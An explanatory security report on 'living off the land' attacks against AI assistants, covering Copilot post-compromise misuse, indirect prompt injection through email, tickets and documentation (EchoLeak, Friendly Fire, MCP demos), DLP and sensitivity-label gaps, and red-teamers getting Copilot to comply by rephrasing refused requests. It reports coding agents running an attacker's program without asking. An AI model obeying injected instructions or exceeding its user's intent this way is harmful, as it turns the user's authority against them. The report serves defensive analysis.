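# Living-off-the-land attacks on AI assistants

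## What living off the land means, and what an AI assistant offers an intruder

In a living-off-the-land attack, an intruder does harm with legitimate tools already on the victim's system instead of bringing in malicious software (malware). Most are tools that administrators use to run the machines, such as command lines, scripting languages and remote-control programs. Either the organisation installed them or they came with the operating system, so security software tends to trust them, and an intruder's commands can look much like an administrator's.

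In this report, an AI assistant is a product built on a language model that reads a user's data and can act through tools, for instance by searching files or sending email. People call it an agent when it carries out several steps by itself. Security researcher Michael Bargury applied the phrase "living off the land" to one such assistant, Microsoft's Copilot, in a talk at the 2024 Black Hat conference. How well the comparison holds depends on how living-off-the-land attacks work on ordinary computers.

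### Ordinary computers

Attackers live off the land after they have broken in. Ongun, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, assume an adversary who has already got into a company network, say by tricking an employee, and now wants to explore it, move to other machines and stay unnoticed. Such an adversary has a foothold, such as a stolen account or a program running on one of the victim's machines.

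PowerShell is the standard example of a legitimate tool that intruders use once they are inside a system. Microsoft ships this scripting language and command-line tool with Windows. Administrators use it to automate repetitive work and run commands on distant machines, and intruders use it for the same things. Many publicly known intrusions, including some by ransomware groups, have relied on it after the initial break-in, according to *Keeping PowerShell* (2022), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and British and New Zealand counterparts.

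One of the more obscure tools is Certutil, a Windows program for managing digital certificates that can also download files from the internet and decode them. MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of attackers' methods, lists more than a dozen groups that have used it, and records that attackers used it to decode an archive in a 2025 campaign of data-wiping attacks in Poland. In such cases, attackers use the trusted tool to fetch or unpack their own files. Many intrusions combine living off the land with malware, so the term describes a technique better than a whole intrusion.

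Public catalogues list programs that can be used this way. LOLBAS, *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)*, covers Windows. Each listed file must have Microsoft's digital signature and some "unexpected" function. With a few exceptions, the project leaves out uses that Microsoft intended. GTFOBins lists Unix programs that can be used to bypass local security restrictions on misconfigured machines. A later catalogue, LOLAI, covers AI tools.

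Deleting everything in the catalogues would not work. Parts of Windows fail to run properly without PowerShell, and defenders who block it lose a good source of logs, so NSA and its partners recommend configuring and monitoring it instead. CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land* (2024), written with nine other agencies from five countries, likewise advises against blocking the wider family of tools indiscriminately, because administrators need them. It does recommend uninstalling software that a given machine does not need and settling on a small set of administrative tools. NSA and its partners also advise uninstalling the outdated version 2 of PowerShell, which attackers can use to get round newer protections.

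A scanner also can't recognise the misuse from the file. Traditional antivirus software compares files with known malware, often by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. When an intruder runs certutil, the file is Microsoft's own, so its hash and signature are genuine. CISA warns that these marks of trust mislead defenders into thinking a tool is safe no matter who uses it.

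An attacker's use of a program differs from legitimate use in who runs it, when, and with what instructions. This difference is at least partly detectable. Ongun and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of commands collected by a Microsoft security product to separate malicious commands from benign ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 96%. They note that older methods based on fixed rules raise many false alarms because administrators and developers run the same programs.

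In practice, detection falls well short of that result. CISA's red teams, which test organisations' networks by attacking them with permission, regularly use living-off-the-land techniques, and the defenders rarely detect them. CISA attributes much of this to organisations having no record of normal activity to compare against and leaving logging at its default settings. Three of PowerShell's main logging features, for example, are off by default.

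### What the 82% figure counts

Writers often use a statistic from the security company CrowdStrike to show how common living off the land has become. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) classes 82% of the company's detections in 2025 as "malware-free". That is not the share of attacks that live off the land, though some researchers have read earlier editions that way. *Living Off the LLM*, by Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), cites CrowdStrike for the claim that attackers used such techniques instead of traditional malware in six out of ten detections.

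The malware-free category is wider than that. CrowdStrike's 2020 definition, quoted in CPO Magazine's *Malware-Free Attacks Step up the Pace*, covers any attack whose initial tactic "did not result in a file or file fragment being written to disk". It includes logging in with a stolen password, whether or not the intruder then uses an administration tool. It also includes malicious code that runs only in the computer's memory, which most people would call malware. Chris Clements, of the security firm Cerberus Sentinel, objected that "malware-free" and "fileless" are different things. Because the definition concerns the initial tactic, an attack that ends in ransomware can still count as malware-free.

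CrowdStrike may have changed its method since. ITPro's *Malware-free attacks surged in 2024* describes the category as intruders using existing tools instead of malware after they break in, which is much closer to living off the land. The figures for earlier years also conflict. Dark Reading's *Most Cyberattacks in 2019 Were Waged Without Malware* gives CrowdStrike's figure for 2019 as 51%, ITPro gives 40%, and the 2026 report assigns the 51% to 2020. The figures rise over time in every version, but the size of the rise depends on which starting figure is used.

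The 82% figure covers only what CrowdStrike detected, so it leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed, and a detection is not necessarily a successful attack. It still supports the conclusion that a defence that looks only for malicious files will miss most of what CrowdStrike detects. An intruder who misused an AI assistant through a stolen login would probably fall within the 82%, but the figure does not show how many have done so.

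### The parts of an assistant

The language model at the centre of an assistant takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a mailbox. Ordinary software around the model, the application, does the rest, and the parts that matter for security are these:

- **Context** is all the text that the model receives before it produces a reply: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, and any documents or search results that the application has added.
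- **Tools** are functions that the assistant can call, such as searching mail, reading a file or running a command. The model writes out a structured request, known as a tool call, and the application executes it.
- **Connected data** is whatever the tools can reach. In an office this may include mailboxes, shared drives, calendars and chat.
- **Memory** consists of notes that the application saves from one conversation and puts into the context of later ones. A false or hostile note can therefore have effects long after the conversation that produced it.
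- **Identity** is the account under which tool calls reach other systems. Many assistants act as their user, with a token, a kind of digital pass, that the user or the employer has granted. Others have an account of their own, which may be able to see more than the person asking.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee types "summarise my unread mail" into an office assistant that acts under the employee's own account. Details vary by product, but a typical sequence is as follows.

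1. The employee signs in. The sign-in service checks a password and perhaps a second factor. After that, the system treats whoever is using the session as the employee.
2. The application assembles the context from its standing instructions, any memory and the request. It normally checks no permissions here, since it is only putting text together.
3. The model produces a tool call asking for unread messages. The application can check that the tool is one the employer allows, and for riskier actions, such as sending mail, it may ask the user to confirm. Reading mail usually goes ahead without a question.
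4. The application passes the call to the mail server along with the employee's token. The server checks that the token is valid and covers this mailbox. This is a firm check, but it concerns the account. The server has no information about why the request came or whose words led to it.
5. The messages come back and the application adds them to the context, including whatever strangers wrote in them. Some products scan for suspicious text at this point. No permission system marks one sentence as information and another as an order.
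6. The model writes the summary. It could equally produce another tool call, in which case the sequence returns to step 3.

The permission checks here all concern accounts and tools. If an intruder has taken over the employee's session, every check after the first works as designed and lets them through. Step 5 is open to an outsider with no account, who only needs to send an email.

That outsider's method is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the stranger's email as text, with nothing that reliably separates them. For example, someone could send a message telling the assistant to look up other mail and include it in a reply. CrowdStrike describes a real case with a narrower aim, in which attackers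 hid text in a phishing email to confuse the AI system sorting incoming mail, so that the email would be more likely to get through. The company adds that such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale against AI security tools. That finding covers mail-sorting and similar systems, and doesn't show how assistants with broader tools would fare.

### The confused deputy

The underlying weakness is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing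 file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, and could not state which one it was using for which file. Hardy finds that the obvious repairs fail. Checking for the billing file's name leaves the other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare's programmers then added a way for a program to switch explicitly between its two authorities, but they soon met programs that needed more than two. Hardy prefers the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and they could not give it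 one that they did not have.

An assistant that obeys an instruction in a stranger's email is a confused deputy in this sense, because it carries out the stranger's instruction with the authority of the user's account. The assistant is, if anything, harder to fix than Tymshare's compiler. The compiler had separate pieces of code for writing statistics and for writing debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model has no such separate places for the user's request and the stranger's text, so designers who want to keep the two apart have to build the separation around the model.

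Hardy's story fits a stolen account less well, because the intruder uses the assistant with the victim's own authority and the mistake happened earlier, at sign-in. The story fits again when the assistant runs under its own account, with wider access than its users have. An intruder, or a curious employee, may then use the assistant to get information that their login alone would not give them.

### What the intruder gains

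The first attraction is broad access. An assistant connected to mail, files, chat and calendars puts them all behind a single connection that somebody has already authorised. Without it, the intruder would have to find each system and work out how to search it. Zeki Turedi, an executive at CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, told ITPro in *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* that organisations are giving agents "the full privilege of the human user", and that an agent can reach much further across a company than PowerShell can. The contrast with PowerShell seems exaggerated. CISA describes intruders using PowerShell to manipulate cloud systems as well as local ones, and an assistant confined to one mailbox reaches less than a good administrator's script.

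An assistant also takes instructions in plain language, so an intruder needs less technical knowledge to use it. Somebody had to discover that a certificate manager can download files, and an intruder has to know this to exploit it. Asking an assistant for every contract that mentions a certain customer takes no comparable skill, and the intruder doesn't need to know where the company keeps its contracts. However, an assistant is less reliable than a script, which does the same thing each time, because a model may refuse a request or get the answer wrong.

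An intruder also benefits from the assistant's trusted status. The employer has approved it, its network traffic goes to an approved provider, and where it acts under the user's account, its tool calls can appear in other systems' logs under the user's name. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that ITPro cites, 68% of respondents said they could not accurately distinguish the activity of agents from that of people. Certutil is similar in that it is a genuine program, and only the way someone uses it reveals misuse. However, security products already collect the command text that shows how certutil was used, while much of the evidence of an assistant's misuse is in a conversation that the organisation may not have kept.

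## How the category differs from remote injection

Michael Bargury's 2024 talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot* is named after living off the land, but half of its demonstrations needed no foothold. Bargury is a former Microsoft security architect who co-founded Zenity, a company that sells protection for AI agents. Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) lists six videos, three of them labeled "post-compromise". In these the attacker already controls an employee's account and uses Copilot to access confidential material or write deceptive emails to the employee's colleagues. In the other three, labeled "RCE" for remote code execution, the attacker is an outsider who only sends a message.

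Bargury's Black Hat slides, *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), start with an attacker who has already compromised an account. Copilot helps this attacker profile the victim, get round the company's data-loss controls and automate targeted phishing. It doesn't provide initial access or a way to exfiltrate data, which means moving stolen data to a place the attacker controls. The slides then turn to remote attacks, which address both failures.

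Bargury treats the two parts as different subjects. His follow-up article, Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), covers only the remote attacks and leaves the "Living-off-the-Land techniques" for another post, so he reserves the phrase for attacks from a compromised account. The talk's own abstract, *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues, 2024), blurs this distinction by pitching the whole talk to a hacker "post-compromise". *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) also blurs it, describing LOLCopilot, the tool Zenity released with the talk, as a way to demonstrate prompt injection, whereas Zenity describes it as a tool for working from a compromised user's account.

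### The analogy with remote code execution

Bargury's recipe for a remote attack has three parts: a way in, a jailbreak, and a way out or a way to cause impact.

An attacker can get in through anything that an outsider can write and Copilot will read. An email, a Teams message or a calendar invitation is enough, and the victim does not have to open it. The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will ask, so that Copilot picks up the message when it looks for an answer. Bargury considers this guess easy, because Microsoft suggests requests to its users, starting with one for summarising email.

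A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to disregard its rules. Here, it has to make Copilot treat the message as new instructions that override both Microsoft's standing instructions and the victim's question. The attacker then needs Copilot to do something harmful, such as sending data out through a web search or an added plugin, or giving the victim a false answer.

Remote injection means controlling an assistant from outside through indirect prompt injection. Zenity Labs compare it to remote code execution, a flaw in ordinary software that lets an outsider send data which a program wrongly runs as code. Security teams treat remote code execution as one of the worst kinds of flaw. In both cases, an outsider gets data into the application, and the result matters only if the application can do something harmful. The difference is that an assistant wrongly treats the data as instructions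 rather than code. On the slides, Bargury crosses out "Code" and writes "Copilot" to make "remote Copilot execution", for which remote injection is the more general term.

Bargury also has a deeper reason than the matching list. An ordinary application does what its developers wrote, while an assistant combines its functions afresh for each request. He suggests thinking of each combination as a small application, built on the spot with the user's request as its specification. Someone who can change the specification is then close to writing the program. He concedes that this is not literally what happens, since no one writes any code, but it explains what he said in TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024): "I can do whatever Copilot is able to do on your behalf."

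That sentence also shows that the analogy, though good on how an outsider gains control, is weaker on what the outsider can do next. Code running on a computer can usually do anything that the account running it can do, including installing more code. By default, the Copilot of 2024 could search company data, query Bing without opening the pages it found, and write answers. It could delete files or send email only if somebody had added plugins for that. Bargury's statement that the impact is the same is therefore too strong for a default installation.

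The label is also easy to take literally. BornCity's *BlackHat 2024* (2024) announced a "remote code execution attack on M365 Copilot via email" in its headline, though Schwartz points out that copilots follow instructions and perform operations but do not run code.

### Two separate questions

In the "RCE" demonstrations, Copilot searched and answered as it does for any employee, without running a program supplied by the attacker. Lazzaro (2024) observed in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* that all the attacks in the demonstration relied on using Copilot as Microsoft had designed it.

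Living off the land is commonly defined as attacking without introducing code, so the term covers the remote attacks too. Bargury instead divides attacks by whether the attacker already has a foothold.

On ordinary computers there was little reason to separate the two questions, because an attacker can't use PowerShell without a foothold. Even a booby-trapped document that starts PowerShell does so through a macro, which is code the attacker introduced. An assistant that reads mail is different because a stranger can reach its tools with text alone.

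Taken separately, the questions give four combinations:

| | Built-in capability does the harm | Introduced code does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker gains control through content** | EchoLeak (2025): hidden instructions led Microsoft 365 Copilot to put private data into a link to an attacker's server | Friendly Fire (2026): a library's documentation led coding agents to run an attacker's program |
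| **Attacker has a foothold** | Post-compromise Copilot demonstrations (2024): an attacker in a stolen account used Copilot to find confidential material | PyTorch Lightning (2026): a tampered software library stole credentials |

Of the four cases, only the one involving PyTorch Lightning, a library for training AI models, was an attack on real victims. Researchers produced the other three. Aim Labs found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it. Software developer Simon Willison considers EchoLeak a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen other products. The PyTorch Lightning case was ordinary malware. The tampered library gave the attacker both the foothold and the means of theft, so the attack did not need an AI assistant.

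Two demonstrations from Cato Networks (2025) used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools through programs called MCP servers. In the first, a malicious server disguised as a harmless utility ran commands on the victim's machine. In the second, a plain text document caused a legitimate server to encrypt the victim's files. A malware scanner could look for the malicious server in the first attack, but the second used only legitimate programs.

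### Friendly Fire

Friendly Fire is the clearest example of content that leads an agent to run a foreign program. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organisation, published it in July 2026. They attacked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, while the agents were checking other people's code for security problems, a use that both companies advertise.

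Both agents were in an auto-approval mode, in which a classifier lets the agent run commands it rates as safe without asking the user and refers the others to the user. Milanov and Khlaaf describe the configuration as out-of-the-box, meaning they added no plugins or special configuration files. However, The Hacker News (2026) points out that the user has to switch the mode on.

The researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. One was a compiled program that carried the attack. Another was a script that appeared to run well-known code-checking tools and also started the program. A decoy file of harmless source code looked like the source of the compiled program. The library's main documentation file recommended the script as a routine security check.

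They then asked the agent to test the library's security. The agent read the documentation, found the script, inspected the script and the program, and rated them safe. Since running a security check fitted the request, it ran the script without asking, and in some runs it started the program directly. Either way, the attacker's code ran on the user's machine. Nothing in geopy itself calls the program, so a developer who only used the library would not have run it.

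The wording had to be mild for the attack to work. The maintainer of another library, jqwik, had earlier planted a blunt order for agents to delete its tests and code. Claude Code caught that order, though other agents did not. Friendly Fire's documentation contains only the kind of advice that many projects give contributors, and no orders.

Milanov and Khlaaf prepared the files for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same files worked on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the program and its decoy were not part of the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program did not match its supposed source, but both ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether geopy's code contained prompt injections, neither model found any.

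They report repeating the attack "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate. The experiment ended as soon as the program ran, with no attempt to gain further privileges or reach other machines. When The Hacker News reported on the attack in July, nobody was known to have used it against real victims.

The two researchers conclude that better models will not remove the weakness, because language models are inherently prone to prompt injection. They advise against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. In an accompanying summary, the AI Now Institute goes further and calls agentic AI unfit for national security and safety-critical work.

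Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts the diagnosis but doesn't think it rules out using AI for defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a common arrangement in which a single process combines untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems, with a classifier as the only safeguard. He would separate the three. The experiment fits this narrower reading better, since it tested only that arrangement. The prediction about future models may well be right, but it rests on an argument about how language models work, and results from four models cannot settle it.

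Friendly Fire depended on the agent's command line, but the harm came from the foreign program. The agent acted like an employee who opens an infected attachment, which people wouldn't normally call living off the land.

### A strict and a broad sense

For an AI assistant, "living off the land" can reasonably mean two things. In the strict sense, an attacker who already has a foothold uses the assistant's built-in capabilities to do harm. The broad sense covers any attack that does harm through those capabilities, however the attacker gained control. EchoLeak fits only the broad sense, and Friendly Fire fits neither. This report specifies the sense where the difference matters.

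The term is used both in a strict sense, for attacks that begin after a break-in, and in a looser sense that includes attacks with no foothold. *Living off the Local Model* (2026), which examines language models built into web browsers, uses the strict sense and covers what an attacker can do after breaking in. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) uses the phrase "Living Off AI" for an attack with no foothold. An outsider files a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When a support engineer has an assistant process the ticket, the assistant follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

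SecurityWeek's *Living off the AI* applies the category even more loosely. It was written by Etay Maor, who works at the same company as Waizel and colleagues. It includes hidden instructions and poisoned memory, but also criminals who build phishing sites with AI web-design services. Those services are not the victim's tools, so the last example falls outside even the broad sense.

Counts of these attacks are hard to interpret because people use the term loosely. CrowdStrike calls its version "living off the AI land", and ITPro reports that the company saw attackers abuse legitimate AI tools at dozens of organisations, both to generate malicious commands and to steal data. ITPro does not break that figure down by how the attackers gained control, so it is evidence that attacks in the broad sense happen, but it cannot be used to count attacks in the strict sense.

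Some cases are hard to classify in either sense. In July 2025, Amazon dealt with a tampered version of its coding assistant, Amazon Q, that contained instructions somebody had inserted for the assistant. According to Fortune (2025), this version passed Amazon's checks and was publicly available for two days, and Amazon said that it affected no customer resources. The attacker altered code, but the alteration added text for the assistant to act on, and the assistant would have done any damage with its own tools.

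A workable test is whether the same harm could still happen without the attacker's program. It could with Amazon Q, if the instructions reached the assistant by another route, but not with Friendly Fire.

### Attacks that combine the parts

One might object that the distinction is useless because real attackers can combine the categories. Waizel and colleagues sketch an attack that uses both kinds of control and both kinds of harm. The attacker steals a business partner's email account and uses it to file a ticket with hidden instructions. An employee's assistant processes the ticket and adds a link to every open item in the company's tracking system. An engineer clicks the link, and malware reaches the engineer's machine.

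That attack is only a scenario, but real attacks have mixed the two kinds. In the Nx attack of August 2025, malware on developers' machines used the developers' own coding agents to search for secrets. One kind of attack can also make the other possible. In one of Bargury's remote demonstrations, Copilot sends its user to a fake login page. A password typed there would give the attacker the compromised account that the post-compromise demonstrations start from.

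The objection holds for whole attacks, for which a single label is often useless, but labelling individual steps is useful because each kind of step calls for a different defence.

Confirmation prompts are the simplest example of the difference. If an assistant has to ask before it sends an email, the user can reject one that a stranger's message told the assistant to send. In a stolen session, the intruder answers the prompt and will approve the email.

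Bargury wants companies to screen incoming messages for hidden instructions, which he calls "promptware", as they already screen for malware. That screening would also do nothing about an intruder who types requests straight into the assistant. Ending the stolen session would get rid of this intruder but would not protect against the next malicious email.

To limit the harm, companies can scan for malware, allow only approved programs, or confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what programs inside it can touch. These defenses all act on introduced code. They might have stopped Friendly Fire's program, but they don't help when Copilot searches a mailbox it is allowed to search, because no code has been introduced. In that case, the owner has to limit the assistant itself. Security researcher Johann Rehberger recommends this in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at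 DEF CON* because, he argues, prompt injection has no deterministic fix. These limits also help against an intruder with a foothold, although the intruder keeps whatever access the stolen account has without the assistant.

In the stolen partner account scenario, a defender has several separate chances to stop the attack, and the failure of a measure at one step is little evidence about whether measures at the other steps will work.

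This answer fails when the built-in capability is a command line, because anything an agent types there is already a kind of code. The agent can download a program, write one, or combine tools already on the machine to the same effect.

Two research projects tested attacks close to this border. For *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), researchers built agents with command-line access and tried to make them install and run malware. One version of the malware ran entirely in memory, so a scanner that checks files on disk could have missed it, but it was still introduced code. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme hid instructions in code repositories that contained no obviously malicious code. Claude Code then ran commands that gave an attacker remote access to the developer's machine.

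One could class the commands in the 0DIN case as introduced code, because the attacker chose them, or as built-in capability, because the agent's own command line ran them. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, since removing the command line would stop the attack either way, and a sandbox would contain it. However, a coding agent without a command line cannot run tests for the code it writes, and sandboxes can be flawed. Milanov and Khlaaf cite two flaws reported in 2026 in Claude Code's sandbox.

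The distinction between content and foothold can also be unclear. Bargury and colleagues describe using Copilot plugins to plant a backdoor in other users' conversations. The attacker has a foothold in one account, but for the other users the attack comes from outside their accounts, through something their Copilot reads or uses. Securing the first account and screening what the other assistants take in are both reasonable defences.

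How often attacks involve introduced code depends a good deal on the product. In Straiker's *STAR Labs Threat Report* (2026), 36% of successful attacks on coding agents reached remote code execution, while 91% of successful attacks on productivity agents ended in data exfiltration. Straiker sells protection for AI agents, and its percentages cover only successful attacks, so they don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. The contrast is still what one would expect from the tools involved. An attacker cannot execute foreign code through an office assistant that can search and write but cannot run programs, so for such a product the distinction between built-in capability and introduced code remains clear.

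## Misusing an office assistant from a compromised account

An intruder who is signed in as an employee can question the office assistant directly, without tricking it, and it will answer from whatever the employee's account can reach. Zenity's LOLCopilot automates this for Microsoft 365 Copilot by passing it requests from a command line, so an attacker can send a long series of them without typing each one. According to the abstract of Bargury's 2024 Black Hat talk, the tool works with the default settings in any organisation that has Copilot.

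### From reconnaissance to phishing

Zenity Labs' *Research Drop for Hacker Summer Camp 2024* (2024) lists three LOLCopilot modules. The first, "whoami", is named after a command that prints the current user's name. According to Zenity, it queries Copilot for the victim's closest collaborators, their documents and any password-reset emails. Reset emails show an intruder which other services the victim uses. According to the Black Hat slides, Copilot also has information on the victim's role, their manager and the manager's role.

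The second module, "dump", collects the material whoami has found. It relies on bypassing data-loss prevention (DLP), the rules companies set to keep sensitive material from leaking.

The third module writes phishing messages. Zenity Labs' *Phishing is Dead, Long Live Spear Phishing* goes through the process by hand, using the account of a fictional employee, Kris. The attacker asks Copilot who works most closely with Kris, then asks for each person's address and latest exchange with Kris. One of them, Jane, is waiting for Kris to send a file of company guidelines. The attacker asks who else was copied into the conversation, to reach more people, and has Copilot write the reply. LOLCopilot repeats these steps for every collaborator.

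Copilot only drafts the message here. The attacker, or a script, then attaches a malicious file with the expected name and sends the message. Only the preparation counts as living off the land, because the attachment is code that the attacker brings in from outside.

Attackers can also commit fraud without the attachment. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a demonstration in which attackers controlled a chief executive's mailbox. Within seconds, Copilot briefed them on the most sensitive financial documents in it, including a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. The attackers then wrote as the chief executive to ask for a change of bank account. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Can Weaponize Microsoft Copilot to Hijack CEO Accounts* (2026) explains that this was a proof of concept that began in an ordinary employee's inbox.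 Executives may well be among the first to get an assistant. Bargury's slides include a joke about a "low risk" Copilot pilot whose 100 users are the entire executive team.

### How a label is meant to follow the data

Even when a stolen account has permission to read a file, an intruder may still have to bypass a second layer of control that many companies add on top of permissions. This layer can include sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that a person or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. A label can apply encryption, and data loss prevention (DLP) rules can act on it.

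If Copilot Chat draws on a confidential report to answer an employee's question, the answer displays the report's label, or the highest-priority label if there are several sources, according to Microsoft's documentation. If the employee then has Copilot in Word draft a new document from the report, the document inherits the label and its protection settings. Other controls, such as a rule against emailing confidential files to outsiders, can then apply to the new document too.

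Until a release on 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generated did not automatically inherit a label, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). They now take the highest label in the data that Copilot used. When Kusenberg tested this with papers about an invented company takeover, Copilot produced a Word report already marked "Highly Confidential".

Kusenberg points out that inheritance marks Copilot's output but doesn't limit what Copilot can read. Two other controls do. One is encryption that lets a user view a file but not extract its text, so Copilot can link to the file but won't summarise it. The other is a DLP rule that blocks Copilot from processing items with a certain label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows such a rule working. When asked about a fictitious project that appeared only in a confidential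 email, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

### How unlabelled files and chats escape

Bargury's slides list two gaps in this scheme: companies don't label everything, and Teams messages never have labels. In both cases, Copilot has no label to pass on and a DLP rule has nothing to match. If somebody copies a figure from a confidential report into a Teams chat, the figure loses the report's label, and an intruder who asks Copilot about the subject may get the figure without naming the report.

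Microsoft listed further limitations in 2026. Companies can now put labels on Teams chats and meetings, but Copilot doesn't recognise them. A label on a whole team or a SharePoint site (SharePoint is Microsoft's system for shared files and internal web pages) does not pass to the messages and pages inside it, so a summary of messages from a "Confidential" team is unmarked. A label on a meeting invitation covers the agenda but not the time or the list of people invited.

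Microsoft also tested the first gap. In May 2026 it asked Copilot to summarise an unlabelled file containing sensitive information, which Copilot could access. When the file had a label and a matching DLP rule, Copilot could not process it. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* compares this with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which were connected to the same SharePoint files and all read the labelled file despite the rule. The result is unsurprising, since Microsoft was testing its competitors against a rule written for Copilot. It still matters to a company that has connected a second assistant, because an intruder can ask that assistant to summarise the file instead.

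Microsoft is extending the rules to cover labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, including on local devices, according to its 2026 notice. Copilot Cowork, a newer tool, is due to get a control for unlabelled sensitive files and emails in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). Blocking labelled files requires a premium licence (Bertram, *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, 2026), so some customers have no such rules.

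A correctly configured rule can also fail. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential despite a data loss prevention (DLP) rule against it. The cause was a coding error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft described the error in an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Office365ITPros remarks that Sent Items seems an easy place to test such a rule before release.

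Microsoft replied that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. That is a fair answer for employees reading their own mail, but it is less reassuring when an account has been stolen, because the system treats the intruder as the authorised employee. Even so, the intruder could have opened the Sent Items folder by hand, so the fault saved them work but gave them no new access.

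The same is true of much of what Zenity calls a DLP bypass. As Bertram explains, a DLP rule for Copilot doesn't change permissions, so the user can still open the file, just without the assistant's help. The bypass matters more for what the intruder does next, since an unlabelled summary can pass controls that would have stopped the original file. Label inheritance is a weak obstacle here as well. According to Microsoft, users can always replace an inherited label, and can remove it unless their employer makes labels mandatory. An intruder in the account could presumably do the same.

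### The talk's interim score

Bargury gave a "halftime score" for the post-compromise demonstrations, listing reconnaissance and the DLP bypass as successes, and initial access and exfiltration as failures. The later phishing demonstration added a success, but initial access and exfiltration remained failures. On another slide, Bargury compared Copilot to a house with a closed outside door, where everything inside is "a free-for-all".

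The failure on initial access is a real limit, since the strict case depends on a foothold that Copilot does nothing to provide.

The failure on exfiltration matters less to an intruder who is signed in as the victim, because they receive Copilot's answers directly and can copy them. According to the slides, Copilot could reach the internet only through Bing, and its answers could not contain web addresses or images, which attackers have used to carry data out. These controls stop Copilot from sending data to an outside server. The failure on the slide presumably covers only routes through Copilot itself, which matter most to an outsider who never sees the answer.

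According to its abstract, the talk would also show how to exfiltrate data "without generating logs". Bargury's team did extract data through Bing searches, but in the half of the talk on remote attacks.

### What the assistant adds to a search by hand

An intruder with a stolen account has always been able to search the mailbox and shared files. *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) provides useful evidence on what Copilot adds. Barradell-Johns works on red teams for Pen Test Partners, a British security-testing company. Unlike the demonstrations, his account draws on work inside real organisations.

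His team used to click through SharePoint sites and search for words such as "password". If the client has a Copilot licence, they now also question the assistant that comes with each site. It has found passwords, the names of internal servers, and old security reports describing flaws that may still be unfixed.

Barradell-Johns considers speed one of the main benefits. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) makes the same argument, describing manual exploration as slower and "noisier" because it leaves a trail of access events. Varonis sells data-security products, but Office365ITPros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025), which criticizes the Pen Test Partners article, also says that a well-prompted Copilot lets an attacker retrieve data faster than ever before. Barradell-Johns gives no timings, and the gain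 must be smaller for finding an invoice in one mailbox, which is quick anyway, than for reading through a large company's SharePoint. The default assistant also covers only its own site, so an intruder who relies on it still has to work out which sites to search.

Search by meaning is probably the larger gain for an intruder. A keyword search misses information when the intruder doesn't know the company's name for it, which Barradell-Johns says often happens to his team. With the assistant, they can describe what they want instead, and it will also explain internal acronyms. This gives an outsider some of the knowledge a long-serving employee would already have. The assistant sometimes refuses requests that look malicious, but his team has found that it usually complies when they rephrase the request as an effort to protect the organisation.

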